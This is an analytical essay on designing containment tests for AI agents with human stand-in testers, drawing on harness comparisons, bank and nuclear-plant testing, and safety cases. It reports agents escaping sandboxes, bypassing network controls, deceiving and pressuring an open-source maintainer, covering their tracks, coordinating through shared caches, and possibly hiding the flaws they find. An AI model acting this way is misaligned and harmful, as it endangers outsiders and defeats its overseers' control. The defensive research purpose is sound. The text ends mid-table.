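A human tester normally has a browser, graphical tools and colleagues to ask. An agent has the commands that its harness exposes, plus whatever it can build or reach with them. This difference can make containment look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on the exercise. The tester also has to obey the law and the rules of engagement, and eventually gets tired of a dead end. An agent may break the rules or keep going, so the tester's obedience and fatigue can make containment look stronger than it is. The tester's constant effort to escape can make it look weaker, because a model may never try.

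### Working through the agent's interface

Organisers can match the interface by having the tester work through the agent's harness. The tester types commands in the form the model would use, and the harness runs them in the sandbox and returns the text the model would get, cut off at the same length. Any time limit on commands, such as two minutes, also applies to the tester. The tester has no mouse or second window onto the sandbox unless the agent has them. Colleagues count as tools, so a tester who stands in for an isolated agent works alone.

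The organisers have to copy one configuration, because agents at the same company may have different tools. OpenAI could give agents in its research environment a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. But it intended some workloads to run without internet or tool access, and others to have only limited browsing or package installation.

People still need some help that a model doesn't, such as a notebook and somewhere to draft a long script. A workable rule is to route anything that touches the sandbox through the harness and let the tester use ordinary software for reading and writing. This allows a text editor but not a graphical network scanner. Public vulnerability databases remain a reasonable exception.

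A tester's own tools can reveal some weaknesses and hide others. In the comparison with ARTEMIS, the professionals' tools helped them find the Windows flaw but kept them from finding the one in the old server. If they had worked through the harness, they might have found the server flaw but missed the Windows one.

A tester who has never used the harness will be slow and make mistakes, and may fail more because the interface is awkward than because the sandbox is secure. A day or two of practice in a different sandbox should remove most of this problem. Organisers should also let testers use any tool they can build or reach from inside. During the July incident at OpenAI, an agent used a browser that wouldn't have been on a list of its harness's tools. It had an outside website open a page in the website's own browser, then read the results from the screenshot that came back.

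### One model, two harnesses

A comparison by the security company Lasso suggests how much the harness can matter. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Lasso kept the model, prompt, tools and targets the same and changed only the harness, using either Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK or the open-source framework deepagents. Five models attacked simulated applications in 20 scenarios, from finance to education, and tried to extract hidden prompts, obtain sensitive information or produce harmful content.

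The two harnesses had fairly similar average success rates over the 1,000 attacks, but the gap between them varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well in both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar overall results in both, but each harness was better at a different type of attack. Kimi K2.6 succeeded in about 1 per cent of attacks with the Claude Agent SDK and about 24 per cent with deepagents. If Lasso divided the attacks evenly, each of those rates comes from roughly 100 attacks, and the gap is too large to be chance. Underhill adds that in many cases one harness completed attacks that the other failed entirely, but gives no count.

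Lasso traced Kimi's poor result to a fault in how the harness and the model exchanged messages, which cut many attacks short. A person working through the Claude Agent SDK would not have had this trouble, or would have noticed it and resent the command. A human tester using the harness therefore doesn't face every limit it places on a model. Owners also shouldn't rely on such a fault for protection, because a software update could remove it at any time.

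TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026) reports that changing the harness sometimes determined whether network filters blocked a malicious message. A filter that blocks a tester's own software may let the agent's traffic through, which is another reason to send the tester's commands through the harness.

The comparison is limited as evidence about containment. Lasso is a vendor with a commercial interest in persuading companies to test more than the model, and its agents attacked chat applications, not sandboxes. When Lasso independently checked the attacks that the agents had labelled successful, it found that more than half had failed. In a containment exercise, organisers should count an escape only when evidence from outside the sandbox confirms it, such as the player quoting a file on the host.

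### Agents that acted against outsiders

Professional testers may attack only systems the client owns and has put in scope. A client can't authorise them to deceive strangers or break into another company, and a tester who does either may be committing a crime.

In July 2026, agents in an AISI test went past these limits. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models worked on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

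The most serious actions came from an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5. It tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, then used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI discovered the activity through a security alert on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

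Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the remaining 44 runs, with five other models, had none. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so these figures don't show that Mythos 5 behaves this way a fifth of the time.

AISI says it gave the agents internet access to match what a capable human attacker could do, but the attacker it had in mind is a criminal. A hired tester with the same skills and connection would have had to stop before creating the first fake identity. If a way out of a sandbox depends on deceiving an outsider, the tester can't try it, so the tester's failure to escape makes containment look stronger than it is. The ban on deception matters less for a sandbox with no outside connection, though even there it may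 rule out deceiving the company's own staff.

AISI stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked AISI's systems, so the incident is evidence about rule-breaking, not escape. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood they were acting in the real world. That matters more for judging the model than for judging containment, because malicious code does the same damage whether or not the agent believes the person who approved it is real.

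### What people and agents are told

AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Human testers routinely receive these instructions, so comparing the agents with professionals also means comparing attackers who were given different instructions.

This difference in briefs seems common. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods for attacking AI models (38 manual and 190 automated). Instructions for people usually open with an objective and frequently list what not to do. Instructions for agents typically open by assigning a role, such as an expert attacker, and often state that the agent has no ethical constraints. The review left out red-teaming in cybersecurity, so the contrast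 may be weaker in sandbox exercises. But Anthropic says the prompts in its four incidents also lacked limits, with none stating which systems were in scope or where the model could look for the hidden information.

The wording of a brief can also change how well attacks work. Feffer and colleagues took five real briefs written for people and had a model rewrite each one for three types of harm, at three levels of detail. Another model then generated 100 attack prompts from each of the 45 versions, and the team tried them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Very general and very specific briefs produced more successful attacks than those in between, and short and long briefs produced more than medium-length ones. Including examples in a brief was associated with more successful attacks, while defining the harm was associated with fewer.

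The findings on length, examples and definitions rest on only five original briefs, which probably differed in other ways too. A model carried out all the attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that people respond to wording the same way. The experiment is still a good reason to publish the tester's brief with the result, as Feffer and colleagues recommend.

Organisers could give the tester and the agent the same text, but they may interpret it differently. A professional told to "get out by any means" will assume that the law still applies. If the real agent's prompt will set limits, its developers need to test separately whether the agent follows them. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to stop, and signs that it was on the real internet made little difference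 to its actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

### Simulated outsiders and steps on paper

If an agent might take a step that the tester is forbidden to take, organisers can build a safe substitute for the person or system the step would harm.

| Forbidden step | Substitute | How the substitute can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a member of the public | A staff member who has agreed to play the part | Someone who knows about the exercise will be more suspicious than a stranger |
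| Attacking another company's server | A copy on a closed network | The copy may lack the real server's flaws |
| Using a password that a stranger has leaked | A dummy password that the organisers have hidden | Organisers have to guess how easily an agent would find a real one |

The staff member's suspicion makes deception look harder than it would be, which is an optimistic mismatch. Organisers can reduce the mismatch by mixing the tester's requests into a stream of ordinary ones, without telling the staff member which are which.

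If a substitute is too expensive to build for a step the tester may never reach, organisers can grant the step on paper. The tester writes down what they would do, to whom, and what they expect to gain. If a referee judges the step plausible, the tester receives the result, such as a dummy password or access to another machine, and continues from there.

The final report should then say that the tester got out *given* that the deception worked. If the referee thinks the deception would work one time in five, and the tester has an even chance of finishing the route afterwards, the whole route has a 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 chance of success. The 0.5 comes at least roughly from testing the sandbox, but the 0.2 is a guess, so the report should give the two numbers separately. Rolling a die for the deception would be more realistic, but it would end four exercises in five before the tester reached the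 technical part.

The referee must be someone other than the tester, because a tester who also refereed would have the same power as the AI player in the AI-box games. The AISI incident gives a referee a little guidance. The maintainer refused the code, but AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### When to give up

Most people will drop a lead after two days without progress. This is often sensible, but some of the abandoned leads may have been ways out. Suppose a sandbox offers ten leads, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of working. A tester who loses patience after four has a 19 per cent chance of escaping, compared with 40 per cent for an agent that tries all ten.

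OpenAI's agents put much effort into tasks that may have been hopeless. OpenAI reported that 198 of the 898 tasks in the July evaluation (22 per cent) had never had a solution, and that these made up most of the tasks the agents discussed. Part of the imbalance is probably selection, because an agent that had solved its task had less reason to ask for help. But an agent that had given up wouldn't have asked either. The agent that started the main message board kept working after concluding that its task was impossible.

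According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the main causes of the attack. AISI found something similar in a number of its runs, where a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. At eight hours a day, 34 hours of work would take a person more than four days, with four nights to reconsider the idea.

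Some agents quit much sooner than a person would, as GPT-5.2 did in the container benchmark and Codex did on the university network. The mismatch therefore depends on the model and the harness. An organiser can measure it by giving the agent an impossible task in a closed environment and seeing how long it keeps trying.

The tester can log each lead they abandon, with the time spent and the reason for stopping, so that a second tester or an agent can take up the most promising ones. Payment probably matters too. A flat fee gives a tester little reason to work a third day on an unlikely idea, while a bonus paid only for an escape discourages careful notes on what failed. Organisers could pay for both escapes and careful notes on failed attempts.

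### Siren and the choice to leave

All of this concerns a player who is trying to escape. AISI found that advanced models can reliably escape from sandboxes with common misconfigurations when prompted to. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tests what Anthropic's models do when nobody asks them to escape.

For Siren, Anthropic built 26 sandboxes with five kinds of isolation, from light separation to full virtual machines. Each contains a misconfiguration or a publicly known weakness. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* explains that Anthropic made these flaws easy to find so that the test would measure only whether the model chose to use them. The model gets a routine system administration job that it sometimes can't finish from inside the sandbox. Anthropic places something that would help outside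 the sandbox, such as a file, a credential or a service that imitates the internet. The prompts may include urgency or an instruction to search thoroughly, but they never include permission to leave. A second sandbox, with no connection to the real internet, surrounds the first.

Anthropic tested six Claude models in more than 1,700 scenarios without the safeguards it adds to its products. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that the tests measured whether a model looked or tried to reach outside, whether it used what it found there, and whether it did so in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario would allow, which Anthropic calls misaligned use.

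The four most recent models reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. For two earlier models, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5, misaligned use was 12.7 and 25.8 per cent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports the misaligned-use figures as the rates at which the models "went rogue", which readers could easily mistake for escape rates. Anthropic worries most about misaligned use, but how often a model reaches outside matters more to someone testing containment, because a sandbox has already failed if the model can read what is outside it.

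Anthropic says the rates aren't estimates of how often models leave their sandboxes in ordinary use, since it designed the scenarios to tempt them. It also can't fully explain why the rates fell. It attributes some of the drop to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but says this isn't enough to account for Mythos 5.2's result.

Anthropic also found that the recent models suspected a test in 43 to 67 per cent of scenarios, and the two older ones in 29 and 36 per cent. This suspicion may explain why the recent models behaved better, but there is some evidence against that. In *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), a Russian news report, O'Rahilly says that other experiments suggest Claude may keep to its limits better when it takes the situation to be real. Anthropic's simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident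 is consistent with this. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They did so roughly 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. If O'Rahilly is right, suspicion may have raised the violation rates in *Siren*.

Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the model's instructions, including a ban on using credentials unrelated to the task and an order to stop and report if something was missing. Infobae reports that these additions cut attempts to leave the sandbox by 68 to 96 per cent. The recent models then reached outside in about 2 per cent of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in almost a quarter. In a separate test, a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. Human testers have always been able to report flaws by phoning the organisers.

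### Can it, and will it?

An exercise with a stand-in tester and a test like Siren measure different parts of the same risk. Let *w* be the chance that an agent tries to leave during a run, and *c* the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The chance of an escape in that run is

*p* = *w* × *c*.

The exercise provides evidence about *c* because the tester always tries to escape, while Siren provides evidence about *w* because it makes leaving easy. If *c* is 5 per cent and *w* is 2 per cent, *p* is 0.001, and the chance of at least one escape over 1,000 independent runs is 63 per cent, as in the earlier table. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent without improving the sandbox, *w* would have to fall to about one run in a thousand. Even a test as large as Siren could barely measure that rate, because the model would try to leave only once or twice in 1,700 scenarios.

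The two numbers may also depend on each other. A model that takes an easy opportunity may not spend ten hours on a hard one, so Siren's rates could overstate *w* for a sandbox that is hard to escape. A long attempt also gives the model more chances to stop. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. That may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most of the replays. When many agents are working, one agent's reluctance may not help much. Engadget reports that some of OpenAI's agents objected to certain tasks on ethical grounds, and others carried on in their place.

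The owners should multiply the two numbers if they want to know how often an ordinary model will leave the sandbox while doing its job. If they want the sandbox to hold against a model that is trying to escape, they should set *w* to 1, and a low rate in Siren is then no reason to accept a weaker sandbox.

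## How exercises limit the human or grant extra help

To account for the differences between a human tester and an AI system, organisers can limit the tester to what the AI has, allow more than that, or give the tester an AI assistant. Many exercises will mix these designs, for instance by withholding a browser but supplying a network diagram.

Restrictions, such as limits on notes between sessions or a rule that every command goes through the agent's harness, remove advantages a human tester has over the agent. But no restriction can make a person act every ten seconds or work as a thousand copies, and these remaining differences make containment look stronger than it is. Restrictions can also remove abilities the agent has. If OpenAI had run an exercise in late May 2026 without letting the tester store notes, the exercise would have left out the message board that OpenAI's agents were already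 using.

Extra help for the human tester can make up for a short exercise, or for a barrier that one of many copies of the AI would have got past. However, if the tester succeeds with that help, the success no longer shows that the AI could have done the same.

| Design | What it can correct | Main cost | New error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the tester to the AI's means | The tester's better memory, documents, tools and working time | Fewer flaws found per week of testing | The restriction may remove something the AI has or will soon get |
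| Grant the tester more than the AI has | Too little time, a single attempt, legal limits | Preparing the help and sorting the findings afterwards | A success may depend on help the AI would never get |
| Give the tester an AI assistant | Slow work, gaps in knowledge and part of the difference in copies | Computing power, and containing the assistant | The pair may succeed where neither would alone |

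Banks and nuclear plants also test their defences with stand-ins for attackers they can't hire, and they have written detailed rules for doing so.

### Leg-ups in tests of banks

In the EU, testers attack the live systems of large banks without the defending staff knowing about the exercise. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes the framework for these tests, TIBER-EU. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) turned the method into binding rules under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. Significant banks must run such a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

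The testers have less time than a criminal group and must obey the law. ECB (2025) notes that real attackers may prepare for months, and that knowledge of a bank's internal network is often the hardest thing to obtain by lawful and ethical means. The bank may therefore give the testers information before they start. This should be information an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no legal or ethical limits.

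A leg-up is help that testers receive during the test. Under the European Commission's definition, they must be unable to advance on their own, which can be due to a lack of time or resources, and have no other reasonable alternative. The help can be information or access, such as an account on an internal network. It lets the testers skip the barrier that stopped them and try the next one.

The testers list the leg-ups they may need in their test plan, with a deadline for each. Both the control team (a small group of bank staff who know about the test) and the financial authority overseeing the test must approve the plan. If the testers haven't passed a stage by its deadline, the control team gives them the agreed leg-up. Any leg-up outside the plan needs new approval from the control team and the authority's test managers.

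The testers' report, due within four weeks of the end of the attack phase, and the summary that the bank sends to the authority must both list every leg-up. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on test reports also calls for listing any other allowance the bank made. But the attestation, the formal certificate that the test took place, doesn't have to mention leg-ups, so someone who sees only the attestation may not be able to tell whether the testers broke in or the bank let them in.

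The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks and covers at least three scenarios, so testers who run them one at a time have about four weeks for each. METR's three weeks at Anthropic were a quarter of the 12-week minimum. Under the rules, the length should also depend partly on how much supporting information the bank supplies, which makes information a partial substitute for time.

Organisers of a containment exercise could copy most of this procedure, including an outsider's approval. The analogy is weaker for leg-ups, because giving testers information can make up for a criminal's extra months and lack of scruples but not fully for an AI system's ability to work as several copies at once.

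Suppose a sandbox has two barriers. Each run of an AI system has a 2 per cent chance of passing the first, and a run that passes it has a 50 per cent chance of passing the second. A tester with the same chances escapes 1 per cent of the time, or 50 per cent of the time if helped past the first barrier. But the helped tester gets only one try at the second barrier, while 1,000 independent runs of the AI system get about 20, so the chance that at least one run escapes is over 99.9 per cent.

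The result changes if the 50 per cent is the chance that the second barrier has a flaw, and every run that reaches the barrier would find it. The 1,000 runs together then have about a 50 per cent chance of producing an escape, the same as the tester with the leg-up. A leg-up can therefore be a good substitute for copies if the copies would either all succeed or all fail at the next barrier.

A leg-up also skips the alerts that an agent might have set off at the barrier, which makes monitoring look weaker than it is. A bank can assume that a determined attacker will get in eventually, so it learns a lot from seeing what happens next. But the owners of a sandbox may mainly want to know whether the first barrier holds, and a tester who has skipped it can't tell them.

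### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has held mock attacks on nuclear power plants since 1991, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. In these force-on-force exercises, the attackers try to reach and simulate destroying enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool in a real attack, while the plant's guards try to stop them.

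In the NRC's force-on-force exercises, the attackers play a specified adversary, the design basis threat, whose details are secret. *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* claims only that good security and regular exercises should prepare a plant for an attack equivalent to that threat. The organisers of a containment exercise should likewise limit their claims to the adversary they specify. That could be a system that runs 1,000 copies at ten seconds a step, with 100 million tokens per run and no memory beyond the files it can leave behind. Readers would then know that the result doesn't cover a system with 10,000 copies.

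The NRC gives plants advance notice so that they can provide one set of guards for the exercise and another to protect the plant. In its *Nuclear Plant Security Report for 2012*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has criticised the NRC, put the notice at about six weeks. The group accepted that notice was necessary, although it reduces the surprise. The players also use simulated weapons and explosives. CBS News reported that the NRC argued someone could be shot if an exercise was too realistic and came without notice.

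The US Congress's audit office, the GAO, criticised the exercises in 2003. According to the trade magazine EHS Today, GAO found that plants used more guards than on a normal day, the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and their rubber guns didn't simulate gunfire. The extra guards and untrained attackers made plants look safer than they were. GAO also found that the NRC had made only limited use of available improvements. The NRC later began holding the exercises at each plant every three years instead of every eight, and GAO now lists its recommendation to use laser equipment, which records shots accurately, as implemented. The NRC also began using a mock force trained to its own standards and separate from the plants' guards.

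The NRC revised its design basis threat, the adversary it specifies for nuclear plants, after receiving comments from the industry and others. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) found that this process made the changes appear to reflect what plants thought they could feasibly defend against, rather than what terrorists might do. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of intelligence. An AI company that writes its own specification could face the same suspicion, for example if it specifies 100 copies because its monitoring can handle 100.

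Plants will soon have more control over the exercises. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says the commission voted on 3 April 2026 to roughly halve the resources used for security inspections. After the current three-year cycle, NRC staff will observe one exercise run by each plant's owner instead of running their own. The staff must present a plan for the change by June 2028, although Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) says the NRC-led drills will end by 2028. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* argues that the cuts return oversight to its level before the 11 September attacks. AI companies already run many of the tests of their own sandboxes, though some invite outsiders such as METR.

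In nuclear exercises, a small group of trained people can stand in for an equally small group of terrorists, because both are human and work at the same speed. Human testers can't stand in for an AI system as directly, because nobody can recruit a thousand people who think alike and act every ten seconds. An AI specification will also go out of date sooner, perhaps with the next model.

Containment exercises are safer to run than exercises with weapons, because there is no risk of a shooting and organisers can attack a copy of the sandbox. Advance notice can change how people respond to alerts, though it doesn't change how a network filter behaves. Organisers of bank tests don't tell the defenders about them because, according to the European Commission, staff who knew about a test would probably be more alert than usual. Organisers of a containment exercise can also leave on-call staff uninformed,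 as long as someone who knows about the exercise can step in before the response escalates.

NRC inspectors can rate a plant's performance as effective, ineffective or indeterminate. Containment exercises also need an indeterminate rating, for instance when the tester spent most of the time struggling with an unfamiliar harness.

### A red team stronger than the attacker

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a company could justify granting testers at least as much as the attacker has. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In this example, the attacker has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and wants an AI assistant's help to cause large-scale harm. The safeguards include refusal training, filters on the assistant's inputs and outputs, and account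 bans.

A hypothetical developer hires a red team to get past these safeguards and gives it a set of harmful requests. For each team member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. Members get at least as much access and information as a real attacker would have. They may use the internet, other AI models, black markets and a cash budget. They can also start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker would need the answers in a particular order.

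The team's members are more skilled than the novice attacker and can earn a bonus for getting past the safeguards. They hold no shares in the developer, because a shareholder might prefer the safeguards to pass the test. Under the dominance rule, if this team needs a long time to get past the safeguards, a novice should need at least as long, so the developer can treat the estimated risk as an upper bound on the true risk.

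The developer measures some safeguards separately. In the main test, a tester who would have been banned keeps the account, and the developer adds time to that tester's score. A second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

A formula then converts the hours into expected damage per year:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

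Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers put in, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The integral is therefore the average chance of success per attempt. Safeguards reduce it because getting past them leaves attackers less time for the rest of the attack.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that overly conservative evaluations could be "crying wolf" and burden companies for no good reason. Sandbox owners have the same problem with findings that no current model could exploit.

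### The bound against an AI attacker

The argument no longer gives a conservative bound when the attacker is an AI system. Organisers can give a tester every document and account the AI has, but they can't make the tester as fast as the AI or run copies of the tester. The condition on skill is also doubtful. A professional should easily outperform a novice, but ARTEMIS, using models from 2025, outscored nine of ten professionals.

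Running more copies increases *a*, the number of attempts in the formula. The formula can handle a large *a*, but the developer then has to know the chance of success per attempt much more precisely than a human team can measure it. Suppose a tester works for 120 hours without escaping, and the chance of escape is the same in every hour. The 95 per cent upper limit on that chance is about 3/120, or 2.5 per cent per hour. Even if an agent achieves no more in an hour than the tester does, up to about 220 of 1,000 ten-hour runs could end in an escape. The tester's failure to escape therefore doesn't rule out a high risk, however much information the tester had.

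Fast attacks make it harder for the developer to respond in time. The safety case gives the developer one month to act when the estimated risk is about to cross the threshold. To test whether a month is enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a method that gets any request past the safeguards suddenly appeared. In the simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, partly because each attempt takes a novice more than two weeks. OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems in at most three days, between 11 and 13 July. The safety case leaves threats this fast as an open question.

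The bound can still apply to the parts where the tester matches the AI, such as information and access. Organisers can then copy the developer's approach to bans and test the other parts separately, using scripts to test the effect of speed and repeated runs of a model to test the effect of multiple copies.

When an alert ends a tester's attempt, organisers can record the attempt as stopped and let the tester use the remaining time to keep looking for flaws, provided that the organisers report the later findings separately. Bank tests allow something similar as a last resort. In this practice, called catch-and-release, testers resume after the defenders detect them.

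### A tester with an AI assistant

Clymer and colleagues let their red team use other AI models because the attacker could use them too. In a containment exercise, an AI assistant would instead give the tester some abilities that people lack. It could read source code overnight, recall published flaws, or run as several agents that each follow a different lead.

The tester's supervision limits how much speed the assistant adds. In the earlier example, an agent working at ten seconds a step had 50 steps left and finished before responders who needed 30 minutes. If the tester spends 30 seconds checking each command before it runs, the 50 steps take over 33 minutes and the responders act first. Checking only every fifth command cuts the total to about 13 minutes, but the tester is then responsible for many commands that nobody has read, any of which might break the rules of engagement.

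Organisers may also need an assistant with reduced safeguards, because Anthropic's generally released models have filters that block the writing of attack code. The models in the incidents of summer 2026 ran with such safeguards reduced or switched off, so the organisers would have to contain the assistant as well.

If a human tester and an AI assistant escape together, the result can be hard to interpret. The tester may choose a promising lead and the assistant may exploit it within minutes, although neither would have escaped alone. Containment then looks weaker than it is against the present AI. The result may be closer to what a later model could do, but we can only guess how well a person using today's model predicts that.

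To reduce uncertainty about whether the assistant could have found a flaw without the tester, organisers can have it try alone first, then log whether the tester or the assistant supplied each step. If the assistant had already listed the lead that exposed the flaw among ten others, and the tester only chose it, some copies of the assistant would probably choose it too over many runs. The owners should therefore treat the flaw as one that current models can find.

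### The model as its own tester

When the AI under test already exists, organisers can have that AI attack the sandbox. The test then uses the model's own speed, knowledge and harness, and the model starts each run afresh if it normally does. Organisers can also run many copies and repeat the test after every change to the sandbox, which would be impractical with a hired person.

Anthropic asks its partners to start with a static analysis, in which the model examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, and only then to tell the model to try to escape. The sandbox should have no internet access during the test and should ideally sit inside a second sandbox. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly. Its existing security and red teams are handling the first assessments, and the company wants to move towards continuous testing with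 less human direction.

The July incident showed that models can find serious flaws in their own surroundings. On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent from the internet until the agent bypassed them through the package service. The agents had been assigned to solve a benchmark, not to test the sandbox.

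A model tests only the sandboxes that people assign it. Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. But it says its security work that spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where three of its models' break-ins came to light in July. A human tester assigned the same sandboxes would not have tested those evaluations either.

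Anthropic recommends both lengthy testing and close human supervision, which are hard to combine because nobody can closely watch thousands of runs. Software would have to do most of the monitoring. The test also depends on the model reporting what it finds. A misaligned model could notice a way out without using or reporting it, and evidence from outside the sandbox would not reveal that. A hired tester is much less likely to have a reason to withhold a finding.

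Critics can also object to relying on model-run tests because the tests cover only the present model at its present level of effort. The more reasoning effort OpenAI's agents used in the July evaluation, the more likely they were to join the message board, and some had token budgets far beyond those in OpenAI's products. A short test with a small budget could have missed much of this behaviour. Results for one model may also not hold for the next, since Mythos Preview solved levels of the container benchmark that had defeated every model about two months earlier.

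In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's Codex harness and system prompt reduced attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1 per cent of the baseline. A test with that system prompt would mainly show whether the model obeys it, so organisers who want to test the sandbox have to tell the model to attack it.

Organisers can partly answer the objection by running the test at several budgets. If the model is still finding new flaws at the largest budget, they haven't reached its limit. But a larger budget can't show everything a better model would find. There is good reason to use a well-informed human tester alongside the model, because the tester can find some of the flaws the present model misses, while the model works faster and can repeat attempts more often.

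Using both the model and a human tester also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose the model finds six flaws and the tester finds five, with three in common. The tester found half of the model's six, which suggests that the tester finds about half of all flaws. The total would then be about ten. Together they found eight, so about two remain.

The estimate assumes that the tester is no more likely to find a flaw the model found than one it missed. Both will tend to find the easy flaws, so the true number remaining is probably higher than the estimate. The tester also can't see the model's list beforehand, so some expensive human time will go to flaws the model has already found. An organiser who cares more about repairs than about the estimate should run the model first, fix what it finds and let the tester look for the rest.

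Organisers can then give the model hints about the flaws that only the tester found, as Lin and colleagues did with ARTEMIS. If the model finds a flaw with only a slight hint, the owners should probably fix that flaw before the next model arrives.

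## Reading a result when several mismatches act at once

Counting the mismatches in each direction doesn't show whether an exercise overstates or understates containment, because the size of one mismatch's effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on the others. An exercise with four mismatches that make containment look weaker than it is and three that make it look stronger could still overstate containment overall.

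### Why mismatches don't add up

Suppose an escape needs three facts, as in the earlier example on memory, but each fact is much harder to find. An agent has a 0.3 per cent chance of finding any given fact in an hour's work. A tester without documents has the same chance, and full documentation triples it. The table gives each player's chance of collecting all three facts.

| Illustrative player | Chance of finding all three facts |
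|---|---|
| One agent run of one hour | 1 in 37 million |
| 1,000 such runs, isolated from one another | 1 in 37,000 |
| 1,000 such runs with shared notes | 86% |
| One tester, three weeks (120 hours), no documents | 3% |
| One tester, three weeks, full documents | 29% |
| One tester, nine weeks (360 hours), no documents | 29% |

A thousand isolated copies still have a negligible chance of success, and shared notes don't help a single run because there are no other runs to share them with. But a thousand copies that share notes have an 86 per cent chance, far more than the sum of the two separate effects. That figure would be lower if the copies had the same blind spots or if notes arrived too late for other runs to use.

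Information can substitute for time. In this example, full documentation helps the tester as much as six extra weeks would. Similarly, the hints that Marchand and colleagues gave GPT-5 helped a great deal when it had fewer than 100,000 tokens but made little difference in longer runs. The value of the tester's documents therefore depends on how long the exercise lasts.

Running many copies can also substitute for giving each one more time, but only against some weaknesses. On some of the benchmark's tasks, successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the escape takes a minimum amount of work. A thousand runs that stop before that point would all fail. On other tasks, successful runs varied widely in length, so many short attempts may do better than one long one.

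An agent's speed matters only where safety depends on somebody responding. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) criticises OpenAI for taking about five weeks to act after staff saw a post on the agents' message board. Even agents typing at a human pace would have had ample time in those five weeks.

Sharing a cache between runs can also affect an agent's willingness to attack. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), says that the instructions agents left one another in the shared package cache changed what the recipients did. If one run in a thousand would start an attack on its own, a thousand isolated runs will produce about one attacker, but with a shared cache that attacker may recruit others.

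Two mismatches of similar size and opposite direction may not cancel, because they can affect different escape routes. A tester with three weeks may find a route that takes too long for any one-hour run to complete. The same tester will probably miss a route that works once in a thousand tries. The owners would then fix the first route, which no agent would have reached, and leave the second open for an agent that will find it.

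### One result, two deployments

Suppose a fully informed tester spends three 40-hour weeks in a sandbox and finds no way out. The sandbox can fetch software from a package service, and the tester has a copy of the service that nobody else uses.

In one deployment, a single agent works in the sandbox for an hour with no shared services, and the owners then delete everything. In the other, a thousand one-hour runs take place over a day. They all fetch software from one package service, where each run can read what others have written, and the owners rely on staff to stop the runs after an alert.

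| Affordance | One isolated run | A thousand runs with a shared service |
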